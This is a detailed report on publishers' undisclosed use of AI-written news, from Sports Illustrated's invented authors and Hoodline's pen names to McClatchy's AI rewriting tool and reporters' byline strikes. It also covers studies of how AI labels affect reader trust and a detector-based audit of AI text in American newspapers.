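On November 27, 2023, Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated had published product reviews by people who didn't seem to exist. One was Drew Ortiz, whose profile said he had "spent much of his life outdoors". Futurism found his portrait on a website that sells AI-generated faces. The site regularly replaced its invented authors with new ones, according to The Daily Beast's *Sports Illustrated reportedly used AI-generated authors*. The profiles disappeared without explanation after Futurism asked the publisher about them.

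Sports Illustrated's publisher, the Arena Group, denied that AI had written the reviews. Its statement, which Awful Announcing printed, said that an initial investigation had found the report inaccurate. The reviews came from an outside company, AdVon Commerce, which had assured Arena that people had written and edited all of them. AdVon had given its writers pen names, which Arena said it didn't condone. Arena removed the reviews and ended the partnership.

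Two people involved in making the reviews told Futurism otherwise. One said AI had produced some of the text "no matter how much they say that it's not". AdVon has since said it uses AI for publishers who want it and that Sports Illustrated wasn't one of them. Futurism's reporter, Maggie Harrison Dupré, kept investigating. In an NPR interview that LAist carried, the presenter said Dupré had found AI-written material at the Los Angeles Times, the Miami Herald and Us Weekly, among others, and named AdVon as a major company behind it.

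Whether this case counts as automated journalism depends on who wrote the reviews. If software did, Sports Illustrated's readers saw the most misleading kind of non-disclosure, an invented author with a face and a life story. If people did, the deception was just as bad, but it belongs with Journatic's false bylines. In its denial, Arena addressed only the charge about AI. It did not explain why the magazine had published biographies of people it had never met and could easily have looked up. The staff's union demanded that the company stop "publishing computer-written stories by fake people".

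Arena dismissed two senior executives the following week and its chief executive soon afterwards. According to On the Media, Sports Illustrated said the first dismissals had nothing to do with the reviews.

### Hoodline's pen names

Hoodline began in 2014 as a San Francisco neighbourhood news site with human reporters. Its owner, Impress3, expanded it into a network covering cities across the United States, and in 2023 began filling it with AI-generated articles. The articles carried bylines such as Sarah Kim and Jake Rodriguez, and until early 2024 some bylines came with portraits and biographies. One biography, quoted in CNN's *A national network of local news sites is publishing AI-written articles* (2024), described "Nina" as "a long-time writer and a Bay Area Native".

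The first detailed account came in April 2024, from another San Francisco publication. Gazetteer SF's *Hoodline using AI to generate news stories and journalist profiles* identified five rotating bylines, most or all of them apparently invented. Some had been in use since at least May 2023. Gazetteer SF showed some of the stories to Max Spero, who runs the AI-detection company Pangram Labs, and he called them "straight-up AI spam".

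Hoodline did have a page about its use of AI. The page is dated January 1, 2024, and marked as revised on March 22, although Gazetteer SF wrote that it first appeared in late March. Hoodline said there that AI "may assist in the background" and that a whole team might share one pen name. A reader who found the page would have concluded that several people were writing as Sarah Kim.

On April 9 the publisher gave a different explanation. Hoodline's *Letter From The Publisher* (2024) said that each pen name belonged to a particular variant of an AI model, and that at least two people edited its articles. The names would now carry a badge marking the writing as AI-assisted. The publisher defended the system on commercial grounds, saying that the site had been close to shutting down and that cheap stories brought in the traffic and revenue to pay experienced reporters. The letter also said that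 Hoodline had used automation since at least 2018, under earlier owners, "though you may not have known it".

Hoodline kept the human names. Zachary Chen, Impress3's chief executive, told CNN that he planned to turn them into AI newsreaders for short videos, and that a newsreader couldn't sensibly be called "Hoodline San Francisco". Peter Adams of the News Literacy Project, which teaches people to judge sources, called the badge "an empty gesture toward transparency". His criticism seems fair, since the name beside the badge still looks like a reporter's. The badge does at least appear on the article, unlike the old disclaimer.

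Impress3 also asked the Internet Archive, which stores copies of old web pages, to remove its copies of the invented authors' profiles, and the archive did so in May 2024. Chen complained that other sites had used outdated screenshots to misrepresent Hoodline's current practices. But the archived profiles were the best evidence of what Hoodline had previously told readers, and removing them would have made the story much harder to check if others had not already taken screenshots.

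Exposure doesn't seem to have slowed the business. Miami New Times found that more than 100 stories ran under four AI bylines on Hoodline's Miami site over six days that June, an average of more than four a day per byline. Chen told CNN that the company was profitable and that traffic had grown twentyfold since the purchase. The page saying that AI assists "in the background" was still online in 2026.

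### How the four cases came to light

| Publisher | Who noticed | Time from first stories to exposure | What the firm did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNET | A marketing executive | About two months | Made the label clearer, paused, planned to restart |
| Gannett | Readers on social media | About ten days | Stopped using Lede AI |
| Sports Illustrated | Futurism | Unknown | Deleted the reviews and dropped AdVon |
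| Hoodline | Gazetteer SF | At least 11 months | Added a badge and continued |

The timings can't establish the yearly chance of exposure, p, because they cover only publishers who were exposed. The cases do show how publishers were caught. Breton read a label, Gannett's readers saw broken sentences, and Futurism found a portrait for sale. Hoodline is the only case where somebody used prose style as evidence, and Gazetteer SF also had suspicious author profiles to work from. A publisher that ran competent automated text under a real employee's name, without a label, would have left none of these clues.

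CNET partially disclosed that its finance articles were automated, and someone noticed after about two months. It apparently disclosed nothing about its automated mortgage stories, which ran for at least a year and a half and came to light only because reporters following up on the finance articles talked to CNET's staff. A manager could draw the unfortunate lesson that a half-hidden label is riskier than no label. Gronsky's complaint about the attention the disclosure attracted suggests that at least one person at Red Ventures thought this way. A prominent label from the start would also have prevented the exposure, because readers would already have been told about the automation.

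Employees were a less reliable safeguard than Journatic's history might suggest. Ryan Smith had gone to reporters on his own initiative, but the CNET staff who spoke to The Verge did so after the story was public, and many of them hadn't known enough to reveal it earlier. In October 2023, however, Gannett's journalists noticed that AdVon's reviews on USA Today's website carried the names of people they couldn't trace, and their complaint led Futurism to look into AdVon.

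The loss from exposure, L, varied even more than the time exposure took. Sports Illustrated and CNET had reputations to lose, and CNET also depended on Google. Hoodline's network had little reputation in most of its new cities, and its losses seem to have been small. A publisher that got its text from an outside company could limit its losses by ending the contract, as Gannett and Arena both did. Neither firm promised in its immediate response to label future automated articles.

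Publishers can run AI-written work without knowing it. Tobitt (2026), in *AI journalism mistakes*, reports that the Mississippi Free Press ran an AI-written column credited to an invented author and became suspicious only when the invoice arrived in a different name. Wired had caught a supposed freelancer in the same way a year earlier.

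## 2022 to 2026: Readers ask for AI labels and trust labelled stories less

After the scandals at CNET and Sports Illustrated, the obvious advice to publishers was to label anything a language model had written. Most readers say they want such labels, but people who see one tend to trust the story or its publisher slightly less than people who read the same text without it. *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less*, published in 2022, before the scandals, found that disclosure hurts trust.

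### The 94 percent and the 42 percent

In 2024, 94 percent of respondents to a survey by Trusting News, an American organisation that helps newsrooms earn their audiences' trust, wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. In 2025, 42 percent of its respondents said that a label had made them less likely to trust a story. These figures often appear together, but WVXU's *People want journalists to say when they use AI* (2026) makes clear that they come from separate surveys, so they don't show the same people asking for labels and then reacting badly to them.

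The 94 percent figure comes from readers who chose to take part. Ten news organisations, including the AP and the USA Today Network, collected more than 6,000 responses from their audiences in July and August 2024, according to The Journalist's Resource. Several of the organisations recruited people through boxes or pop-ups on their websites. People who answer a pop-up about AI in the news probably care about it more than the average reader.

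The 42 percent figure has a similar weakness. For Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland added labels to real stories, each ending with a link to a survey. The survey asked whether, in light of the label, people were "more or less likely to trust the story you just read". 42 percent said less likely and 30 percent said more likely. Trusting News at one point incorrectly calls the 42 percent a majority. About 80 percent of respondents had a university degree and 92 percent were white. The survey also had no comparison group, so the result depends on people correctly judging how a label had changed their own minds.

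Toff and Simon's experiment in *Or they could just not use it?* gives better evidence that the same people hold both views. They showed some Americans an AI-written story with a label and others the same story without one. Those who saw the label trusted the publisher less on average, yet 84 percent of them said news organisations should tell readers when they use AI, compared with 81 percent of those who hadn't seen a label.

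A reader who doubts AI-written news has good reason both to want a label and to trust the labelled story less, just as someone with a nut allergy wants a cake's ingredients listed because the list may stop them eating it. This is difficult for publishers, who have to supply information that some readers will hold against them.

### Comfort with AI-written news hardly changes

For Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries that summer. It set quotas for age, gender, region and political leaning, so its respondents were closer to the general public than those of Trusting News. These are the shares who said they were very or somewhat comfortable with each way of making news:

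| How the news is made | Comfortable |
|---|---|
| Entirely by AI | 12% |
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% |
| Mostly by a journalist, with some help from AI | 43% |
| Entirely by a journalist | 62% |

Respondents answered without reading an article or seeing a label, so the 50-point gap between the first and last rows doesn't measure a label penalty. The 12 percent is also less dramatic given that only 62 percent said they were comfortable with news made entirely by a journalist.

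The middle rows may be more useful to a publisher. Adding human oversight to AI-made news raises comfort by nine points, while putting a journalist in charge raises it by another 22. Oversight may add little comfort because readers doubt that it happens. Only 33 percent thought journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it, and the share fell to 19 percent among people who strongly distrust the news.

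In 2026 the institute surveyed nine countries, adding Australia, Finland and Norway. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that comfort with fully AI-made news was again 12 percent, and comfort with AI-made news under human oversight was 19 percent. According to a note on that article, AI drafted it and people edited it. The drop from 21 to 19 percent means little, because the surveys covered different sets of countries and the institute doesn't treat changes of two points or less as meaningful.

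Meanwhile, *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that the share of people using AI every week rose from 34 to 51 percent across the original six countries. If using AI made people comfortable with AI-written news, comfort should have risen too. The institute's larger annual survey is not encouraging either. *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (Reuters Institute, 2026) describes audiences around the world as increasingly uneasy about political, economic and technological upheaval.

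People who use AI more often react better to labels. Among the Trusting News respondents who used AI at least weekly, more than 40 percent said a label made them more likely to trust the story, but they may have liked AI to begin with. Comparisons between frequent and infrequent users give some support to publishers who expect the trust penalty to fade as AI becomes familiar, but the trend over time so far does not.

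AI labels are still unfamiliar. In 2025, 77 percent of people in the six countries used news every day, but only 19 percent said they saw an AI label daily. In the 2026 survey, 24 percent recalled seeing one in the previous week. While labels are this rare, a publisher that uses them stands out from competitors that may use AI just as much.

### The size of the penalty

Toff and Simon recruited 1,483 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read one of three stories generated by HeyWire AI, a Californian start-up. One story was about the film *Barbie*, one about a summit of the BRICS countries and one about the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden, the president's son. All three carried the name of an invented publisher, Intelligent Press. The researchers randomly decided whether each participant saw a label above the text, and separately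 whether they saw a list of the articles the software had drawn on.

Participants who saw no label gave the publisher an average of 5.9 out of 10 for trustworthiness, and those who saw one gave it 5.5. The standard deviation was about 2.35, so the difference in the units of the earlier meta-analysis is

d = (5.9 − 5.5) / 2.35 ≈ 0.17

That is just below the threshold for a small effect and about the size of the penalties in the 2014 German experiment. Language models seem to have made the subject more prominent without much increasing the penalty for a label, at least in this test.

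The true penalty could be somewhat larger, because the name "Intelligent Press" may have made people think of AI even without a label. Among those who saw no label and left a comment at the end, 18.6 percent mentioned AI, although some may already have had the subject on their minds.

The label lowered trust in the publisher but had no clear effect on how accurate or fair people thought the article was. Other researchers found that labels reduce perceived accuracy. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported two experiments on news headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" made people rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. Labelling a headline false had about three times the effect. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt later tested 3,861 people and also found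 that a label lowered the perceived accuracy of a news article, but it had little effect on readers' wider attitudes.

These results can be reconciled. Toff and Simon's participants rated the labelled stories 0.03 points lower for accuracy on a four-point scale. With about half the sample in each group, the experiment could have missed a small drop. Readers who see only a headline also have very little to judge apart from the label, while those who have read a whole article can form an opinion of it.

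Participants trusted the publisher less even though they didn't think much less of the article, so some may have objected to what the label implied about how the publisher runs its business. One told Toff and Simon that news organisations should "pay actual human beings for the work". In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, far more people expected AI to make news cheaper to produce than more expensive, and more expected it to make news less trustworthy than more trustworthy. If readers see automation mainly as a way for publishers to save money, accurate stories won't remove their objection.

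Trusting News and Toff followed this with two larger experiments, also on Prolific. The first, with 3,995 people, used an invented news organisation and disclosed one of three uses of AI. Disclosing that AI had transcribed interviews or analysed documents reduced trust in the organisation by a small but statistically significant amount. Disclosing that AI had written a first draft, which a person then revised, also appeared to reduce trust, but the difference wasn't significant. These results don't show that readers mind AI transcription more than AI drafting, because the estimates are all small and chance can easily put one just over the threshold for significance and another just under it.

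The second experiment, with 2,008 people, used real stories from USA Today and Swiss Info, the Swiss public broadcaster's international service. Labels on AI-written summaries lowered trust slightly, though the drop could have been due to chance, and labels on translations barely lowered it. The publishers' names may have reassured people, as the AP's reputation probably did a decade earlier. But the AI's tasks were also milder, and the labels linked to each publisher's AI policy, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

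Disclosing AI use also reduces trust outside journalism. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments on people and organisations that disclosed using AI for their work. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of AI labels on social media, reports that they lost trust whether they disclosed it voluntarily or were required to. If this holds for publishers, a legal duty to label won't protect a publisher from losing trust, but it would impose the same penalty on competitors who would otherwise not have disclosed their AI use.

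### "Generated", "assisted" and the amount of detail

A publisher can't do much about readers' general opinion of AI, but it can choose how to word its label. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) explains that Altay and Gilardi thought labelled headlines fared worse because people took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had done everything and nobody had checked it. If they were right, a label that truthfully describes a person's part in the work should do less harm.

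The first Trusting News experiment supports this. Some participants saw a label saying only that AI was used. Other labels added, in turn, how it was used, that a person had reviewed the work, and why the newsroom had chosen to use AI. Confidence in the news organisation rose with each addition, but even with the longest label it stayed lower than for a story with no label. Trusting News concluded that learning about the AI affected people more than the explanations reassured them.

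Prajod and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a laboratory study in the Netherlands. They had ChatGPT make small edits to some news articles and largely write others. All participants first read four articles without labels. Sixteen then read eight with a one-line label, and another 18 read eight with a detailed label. On the articles that ChatGPT had mostly written, the one-line label read "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool". The detailed label also described the AI's tasks, mentioned review by human editors and gave an address for reporting errors.

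After each article, participants could spend a token to see its source. At the end of each session they said whether they would subscribe to the fictional publisher.

| | No label | One-line label | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the publisher, out of 15 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Tokens spent per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The fall from 50 to 28 percent is the difference between 17 of 34 answers and 10 of 36, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The unlabelled session always came first, so tiredness or boredom may have made people less willing to subscribe later. The Trusting News experiment had more than 100 times as many participants and is the better guide to whether detail helps, but it included no questions about subscriptions. A long note about AI could conceivably make a publisher seem more honest and still put people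 off subscribing.

Nearly two-thirds of the Dutch participants preferred the detailed label, although it had produced the lower subscription figure. Many of those who preferred one line wanted the option of clicking for more. That seems a sensible compromise if the line itself makes clear what the AI did. The study's one-line label for lightly edited articles didn't make this clear, because it described AI as adding "an extra layer to the editing process". One participant doubted that their mother would understand it.

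Publishers also have a reason to prefer the softer word "assisted" to "generated". In the Dutch study, participants gave lower answers to the subscription question when the label attributed most of the writing to AI, though the groups were too small to compare properly. Calling such an article "AI-assisted" isn't quite a lie, and readers can't check how much of it AI wrote. Two participants raised this risk themselves, and at least one called it "whitewashing". The AP's footnote had already become vaguer by 2023, though nobody has shown that the AP changed it to avoid a penalty from readers.

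### Sources, subject and placement

Listing sources is the most promising remedy in these experiments. In Toff and Simon's experiment, the label reduced trust mainly when the story had no source list. A list shows readers where the facts came from and lets them check. It made no significant difference to trust by itself, so it seems to ease a doubt that the label raises. The Dutch results fit this explanation, because participants asked to see sources more often when the articles carried labels. But more of them cited curiosity about the topic as a reason than cited trust.

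This one experiment is the only evidence for source lists, and some publishers won't want them. HeyWire's software built its stories from other news organisations' articles, so readers of an honest list would learn that somebody else did the reporting and get a link to it. A local paper that uses AI to write up its own council's minutes has much less to lose by listing its sources.

A story's subject has a less consistent effect. In surveys, people say they are more comfortable with AI in lifestyle and arts coverage than in politics. Toff and Simon expected a bigger penalty for political stories but found little difference between the three stories they tested, though each group was too small to settle the question. In the Dutch study, the detailed label lowered trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones. In another experiment that Prajod and colleagues describe, labels made headlines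 on any topic seem less credible, but made people less willing to share them only when they were political.

Whether readers notice a label depends on where it is. In the second Trusting News experiment, more than 80 percent of people noticed a label at the bottom of the article or in a sidebar. Only 44 percent noticed one that appeared when they moved the cursor over an icon, and for translated stories the figure was 26 percent. Trusting News suggests that a label readers have to click on might be a "happy medium", because it gives people the disclosure they want without drawing unwanted attention.

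That advice is hard to defend. A label that three-quarters of readers miss reduces the penalty mostly by leaving them uninformed. CNET's explanation behind the byline had much the same effect. Some readers miss even conspicuous labels. Prajod and colleagues told participants to read the label before each article, and six of the original 40 still missed it in at least one session.

### The readers who react most

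Some readers can lose much more trust than an average penalty of 0.4 points suggests. Toff and Simon found the biggest drop among people who trusted the news most, and no drop among those who didn't trust it at all. People who knew more about how journalists work also reacted more strongly. The first Trusting News experiment found the same pattern with a different sample.

The Trusting News survey of real audiences seems to show the reverse, since people who distrusted the news were more likely to say that a label had hurt their trust. The experiments are better evidence of what a label changes, because they compare ratings with and without one. Someone who already gives every publisher a low rating can't lower it much. Survey respondents only said whether they trusted the story less, and a person who dislikes the media can say yes without having trusted it beforehand.

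If they are right, labels reduce trust most among the readers publishers most need to keep. People who trust the news and understand how it works are probably more likely to subscribe than people who trust none of it. But the detailed labels in the first Trusting News experiment also reassured these readers most, so a publisher that depends on subscriptions has more reason than most to explain in detail how it uses AI.

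Nobody in these studies had to spend money. Prajod and colleagues' participants said whether they would subscribe to a fictional publisher, and Toff and Simon measured trust moments after a single reading. Neither these two studies nor those by Trusting News recorded whether a publisher's actual readers clicked on fewer stories or cancelled subscriptions after labels appeared. The yearly dollar cost of a label, c in the earlier formula, is therefore still unknown. The evidence shows only that the effect on trust is small on average, and it may be larger among paying readers.

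### Whether exposure costs more than disclosure

Advocates of disclosure often argue that readers will forgive a publisher for using AI but not for hiding it. This is plausible, because a reader who discovers hidden AI use has the same doubts about the software as one who reads a label, and also has a new reason to doubt the publisher's honesty.

The experiments on labelled news can't confirm it, because they compared a story with a label to the same story without one. Participants who saw no label didn't learn about the AI before giving their ratings. The experiments therefore measured the benefit of successful concealment, not the effect of being found out. In the first Trusting News experiment, people had as much confidence in a story with no label as in one labelled "no AI used". Readers still give publishers that don't mention AI the benefit of the doubt, as StatSheet and Automated Insights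 counted on them to do.

The most direct evidence comes from outside journalism. In one of their 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that having a third party reveal the use of AI reduced trust more than disclosing it did. That supports the argument, but it is a single experiment, and readers may judge a newspaper differently than they would the people and firms in the experiment.

The real scandals at CNET and Sports Illustrated can't supply the missing evidence. Readers who lost trust in either publication had several reasons to, and nobody measured how much each reason contributed.

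Even if exposure lowers trust more than disclosure does, a publisher can still lose less trust on average by staying silent when exposure is unlikely. The earlier formula applies to trust as well as money. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by the 0.4 points that Toff and Simon measured. If the chance of exposure is 50 percent, silence is the worse choice once exposure would lower trust by more than 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8 points. If the chance is 10 percent, the drop would have to exceed 4 points, enough to take the publisher from 5.9 out of 10 to below 1.9. At 2.5 percent, it would have to exceed 16 points, which is impossible on a ten-point scale.

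This calculation leaves a lot out. A scandal can reach people who never read the original story, and trust may take longer to recover from a scandal than from a label. Both would make silence riskier than this calculation implies. But that added risk won't persuade a publisher that cares only about its ratings and thinks it is unlikely to be caught. When Trusting News tells journalists to disclose, it cites the codes of ethics that favour transparency and the 94 percent of respondents who asked for it, rather than the risk of exposure.

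## 2025 and 2026: Measuring undisclosed AI text, and the retreat from the machine byline

Readers and journalists exposed CNET, Gannett, Sports Illustrated and Hoodline one at a time. In 2025 Russell and colleagues looked for AI text across American newspapers by running a detector over 186,507 articles. They describe their audit as the first on a large scale.

### An audit of 1,500 newspapers

The researchers started with 6,175 newspaper websites and kept the 1,528 with a working news feed, a list of new articles that software can read. About twice a week from June 15 to September 15, 2025, their program collected up to 50 recent articles from each paper. The sample includes small local papers as well as national ones, but it isn't random because it leaves out papers without a feed.

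The detector, Pangram, splits an article into segments and estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote each one. It then labels the whole article human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It labelled 5.2 percent of the articles AI-generated and 3.9 percent mixed, a total of 17,059 articles, or about 9 percent. Readers can't tell from a mixed label how the reporter used the software. The 9 percent probably excludes most template stories, since people wrote the sentences in those.

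| Group of articles | Share flagged as partly or fully AI-written |
|---|---|
| Papers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Smaller papers | 9.3% |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| Crime and justice | 5.2% |
| Owned by Boone Newsmedia | 20.9% |
| Owned by Advance Publications | 13.4% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages, mostly Spanish | 31.0% |

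A typical small paper doesn't use much AI, despite the gap between large and small papers. Pangram flagged less than 3 percent of articles at half of the 750 smaller papers with circulation data. The average is much higher because a minority of these papers use AI heavily, and at least four had more than 90 percent of their articles flagged.

Ownership may matter more than size. Lee Enterprises, Adams Publishing Group and Digital First also run local papers, and Pangram flagged less than 2 percent of their articles. These chains face much the same market as Boone, so a shortage of money can't fully explain heavy AI use.

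Weather stories were flagged at the highest rate of any topic, but they made up less than 1 percent of the sample. Roughly 390 of them were flagged, about 2 percent of all flagged articles, so routine forecasts explain very little of the total.

Some of the undisclosed text comes from outside contributors. At The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, Pangram flagged 4.6 percent of that summer's opinion pieces but only 0.7 percent of news articles. Most of the writers it flagged were occasional guests. It flagged politicians, executives and scientists at the highest rates.

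To find out how often publishers disclosed AI use, the researchers took 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, each from a different newspaper, and looked for any mention of AI. Five articles had one. Russell and colleagues published the final version of the paper in July 2026 in the proceedings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference. The disclosure result is the same, and the overall share is still about 9 percent. The main change in the summary is a new comparison of invented claims, which were 8.2 times as common in AI-generated articles.

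With a sample of only 100, the true rate of disclosure could plausibly be anywhere between about 2 and 11 percent. All five disclosures appeared on environmental stories such as weather forecasts and air-quality alerts. Oregon Live, an Advance site, told readers that generative AI had drafted a forecast from National Weather Service information. The audit quotes the journalist Tom Rosenstiel: "If it's the weather report, who the hell cares?" Publishers probably lose least by labeling stories of this kind.

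According to the first version of the paper, the five articles that disclosed AI use came from the seven newspapers in the sample with a public policy allowing AI. None of the other 93 newspapers disclosed anything. A written policy may push editors to add labels, or careful editors may be more likely to write policies, but seven newspapers are too few to tell which.

### How wrong the detector could be

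All of these figures depend on Pangram, whose makers helped write the audit. Bradley Emi and Max Spero, who co-wrote the audit, also wrote the technical report that introduced the detector. Their company sells AI detection, so it benefits when people learn that AI text is common.

The audit says Pangram wrongly flags one in 100,000 human-written news articles (a false-positive rate of 0.001 percent), a figure that comes from Pangram's own blog. The audit cites three further studies in support, but one of them is by Russell, Karpinska and their colleague Mohit Iyyer, who also co-wrote the audit.

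Readers can check how much the error rate matters with simple arithmetic:

expected false flags = human-written articles × false-positive rate

Nobody knows exactly how many of the articles were written by people, so the table below treats all 186,507 as human-written, which slightly overstates the number of mistakes. The top row uses Pangram's own rate, and the other two rows use hypothetical rates.

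| False-positive rate | Expected false flags | Flagged articles left | Share of all articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 2 | 17,057 | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 187 | 16,872 | 9.0% |
| 1% | 1,865 | 15,194 | 8.1% |

If Pangram wrongly flags human writing a thousand times as often as its makers believe, the estimate falls by only one percentage point. Mistakes could account for all the flagged articles only if Pangram wrongly flagged about 9 percent of human writing.

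Other results in the audit suggest that Pangram's real false-positive rate is well below that. Pangram flagged 0.7 percent of news articles at the three national papers, so its false-positive rate on that kind of writing can't be much higher than 0.7 percent, even if people wrote all of them. It flagged 0.1 percent of opinion pieces from late 2022, when few people had access to a good language model.

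The researchers also collected about 20,000 articles by ten reporters, nearly all of them veterans, who each had at least three flagged articles in the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged almost none of their articles from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but it flagged 16 percent of those from 2023, 36 percent from 2024 and 40 percent from 2025. If Pangram were mistaking these reporters' natural style for a machine's, it would have flagged their old work too. None of the ten told readers about using AI, and none answered the researchers' emails.

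The least reassuring evidence of Pangram's accuracy is a comparison with GPTZero, a rival detector. The researchers gave GPTZero 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human-written and 500 that it had labelled AI-generated. GPTZero agreed on 490 of the human-written articles but only 392 of the AI-generated ones. The researchers think the two programs treat mixed text differently, but that could explain at most part of the gap, because they had already counted GPTZero's "mixed" labels as agreement.

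If GPTZero was right about the other 108, people wrote about 22 percent of the articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated, or roughly 2,100 of 9,800. Pangram's false-positive rate would then be a little over 1 percent, close to the bottom row of the table. GPTZero may equally have missed AI text that Pangram caught, and the 10 articles on which the two disagreed in the other direction suggest that Pangram misses some too. The comparison also left out mixed articles, which make up more than two-fifths of the flagged total, so the estimate is least certain for them.

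Even this pessimistic case hardly changes the finding about disclosure. If people wrote 22 of the 100 articles in the hand check, those 22 had nothing to disclose, and the disclosure rate rises from 5 in 100 to 5 in 78, or 6 percent. The audit is good evidence that newspapers publish a lot of AI text without saying so, but much weaker evidence against any one reporter. At a 1 percent error rate, a reporter who writes 200 articles a year without AI would get two false flags on average.

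### McClatchy's content scaling agent

The audit shows how rarely newspapers label AI text, but not how managers decide what byline to give it. Leaks from McClatchy, which publishes 29 daily newspapers in 14 American states, describe those decisions in unusual detail.

McClatchy had used automation openly in 2021, when it introduced the "Miami Herald Bot", which wrote stories about home sales under its own name. Early in 2026 the company began giving its newsrooms a "content scaling agent", which runs on Anthropic's language model, Claude. Unions in Miami, Sacramento and Kansas City filed grievances over the tool. According to TheWrap's *More Stories, More Inventory*, an editor pastes in links to one or more stories from McClatchy's sites and picks up to five target audiences and a length between 200 and 1,500 words. The tool then rewrites the material for those readers. It can also produce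 a bulleted summary, a video script, or an explainer with phrases chosen to do well on Google.

In April the Miami Herald ran a story of nearly 1,100 words by Howard Cohen about the Publix grocery chain, which was considering removing the scales customers use to weigh themselves. Eight days later the paper published the tool's bullet-point version, which was 212 words long, including a note about AI, and linked to Cohen's original.

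Eric Nelson, McClatchy's vice president of local news, explained the purpose to staff on March 17: "We need more stories and we need more inventory." Each extra page gives the company another place to sell advertising. According to What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*, the company was trying to make up for a $34 million drop in revenue.

Nelson also said that McClatchy needed to use reporters' names to show "authority" with Google. Google does ask for accurate bylines in its guidance, but a reporter's name on a version that the reporter didn't write is not accurate. A credit to the reporter and a link would have been enough to show that the story came from original reporting.

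Weak evidence links human bylines to better search rankings. Fast Company Middle East cites an analysis by the firm Graphite in which people had written 86 percent of the pages that ranked in Google Search. The columnist also reports that on The Media Copilot, a site about AI and the media, articles with human bylines do better on Google than those by its AI writer. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the name, because human-written articles may be better. Nelson's remark is still evidence of motive. Jake Gronsky of Red Ventures had worried that disclosing AI would hurt its sites on Google, and three years later a manager at another publisher gave Google as a reason for putting reporters' names on a machine's work.

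Kathy Vetter, the chief of staff for local news, set out the policy at the same meeting. Reporters whose contracts didn't let them remove their bylines would have to keep them on the tool's stories. If reporters could refuse, McClatchy would use their work anyway, and the story could run under an editor's name. "It belongs to us," she said. She also said a story might not need an AI label if the reporter had substantially reworked the draft, because such labels played down the reporting effort.

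Vetter had a point about credit, since reporters, not Claude, supplied the facts in these stories. But a reader of an unlabelled story could not tell that software wrote the draft or how much of it the reporter had changed.

### The byline strikes

At the Sacramento Bee, staff learned about the tool when an editor asked a reporter to review an AI summary of the reporter's own article (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*). On March 27, a week later, 31 of the 35 members of the paper's union told management they would withhold their names from the tool's stories. TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI* reports that the executive editor, Chris Fusco, met union leaders on April 1 and agreed not to use reporters' bylines.

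Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter and vice chair of the union, told The New York Times that reporters didn't want credit for stories they hadn't written, even ones based on their work. "That in itself feels like a lie," she said, as quoted in Slashdot's *Newspaper Chain's Reporters Withhold Their Bylines to Protest 'AI-Assisted' Articles*. By May, journalists in many of the chain's newsrooms had joined the protest.

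What readers saw that spring depended on which paper they read:

| Newspaper | Union | Credit on the tool's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Centre Daily Times, Pennsylvania | No | "reporting by" the original reporter, "produced with AI assistance" |
| Miami Herald | Yes | "produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter |
| Sacramento Bee | Yes | "edited by" an editor, "produced with AI assistance" |

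All three papers told readers about the AI, so these stories weren't cases of non-disclosure. The Herald's wording is the clearest, because it separates the person who did the reporting from the software that produced the text. At the Centre Daily Times, a reader could easily take "reporting by" for an ordinary byline. Its journalists evidently did, since all seven asked McClatchy to recognise a union after the company began putting their names on AI-written stories, according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI*. (The NewsGuild is a union for journalists.)

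But McClatchy was making disclosure easier to omit. An update on April 7 stopped the tool from automatically adding an AI note to its explainers, a format the company had designed for Google. Someone now had to add the note by hand, a step that editors in a hurry are likely to skip. That month the company also removed its public AI guidelines from the Herald's website. McClatchy didn't answer TheWrap's questions, and both changes may have innocent explanations.

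The reporters won much of what they wanted on bylines. In many newsrooms, managers honoured the strike and put editors' names on the stories, with a note about AI. Journalists in Washington and Idaho, who also walked out in May over pay and AI, got a new union contract in July. In August, the staff of the Centre Daily Times won the right to withhold their bylines.

On September 10, McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised staff at 17 publications. The NewsGuild's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026) says those staff made up about two-fifths of its members at the company. The cuts removed roughly a quarter of the Miami Herald's newsroom, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future*. An anonymous person close to the decision told The New York Times that AI wasn't the reason for the layoffs.

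Nieman Lab was given a recording of an online staff meeting that McClatchy executives held on November 6. *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026) reports that the company plans to build AI agents into its daily work under the name Project Catalyst, and is launching four lifestyle websites that feature AI-generated articles. Executives said that paid digital subscriptions had fallen 17 percent in a year and visitors had fallen 39 percent. The tool's extra stories hadn't reversed the decline, but the totals can't show whether they slowed it or made it worse.

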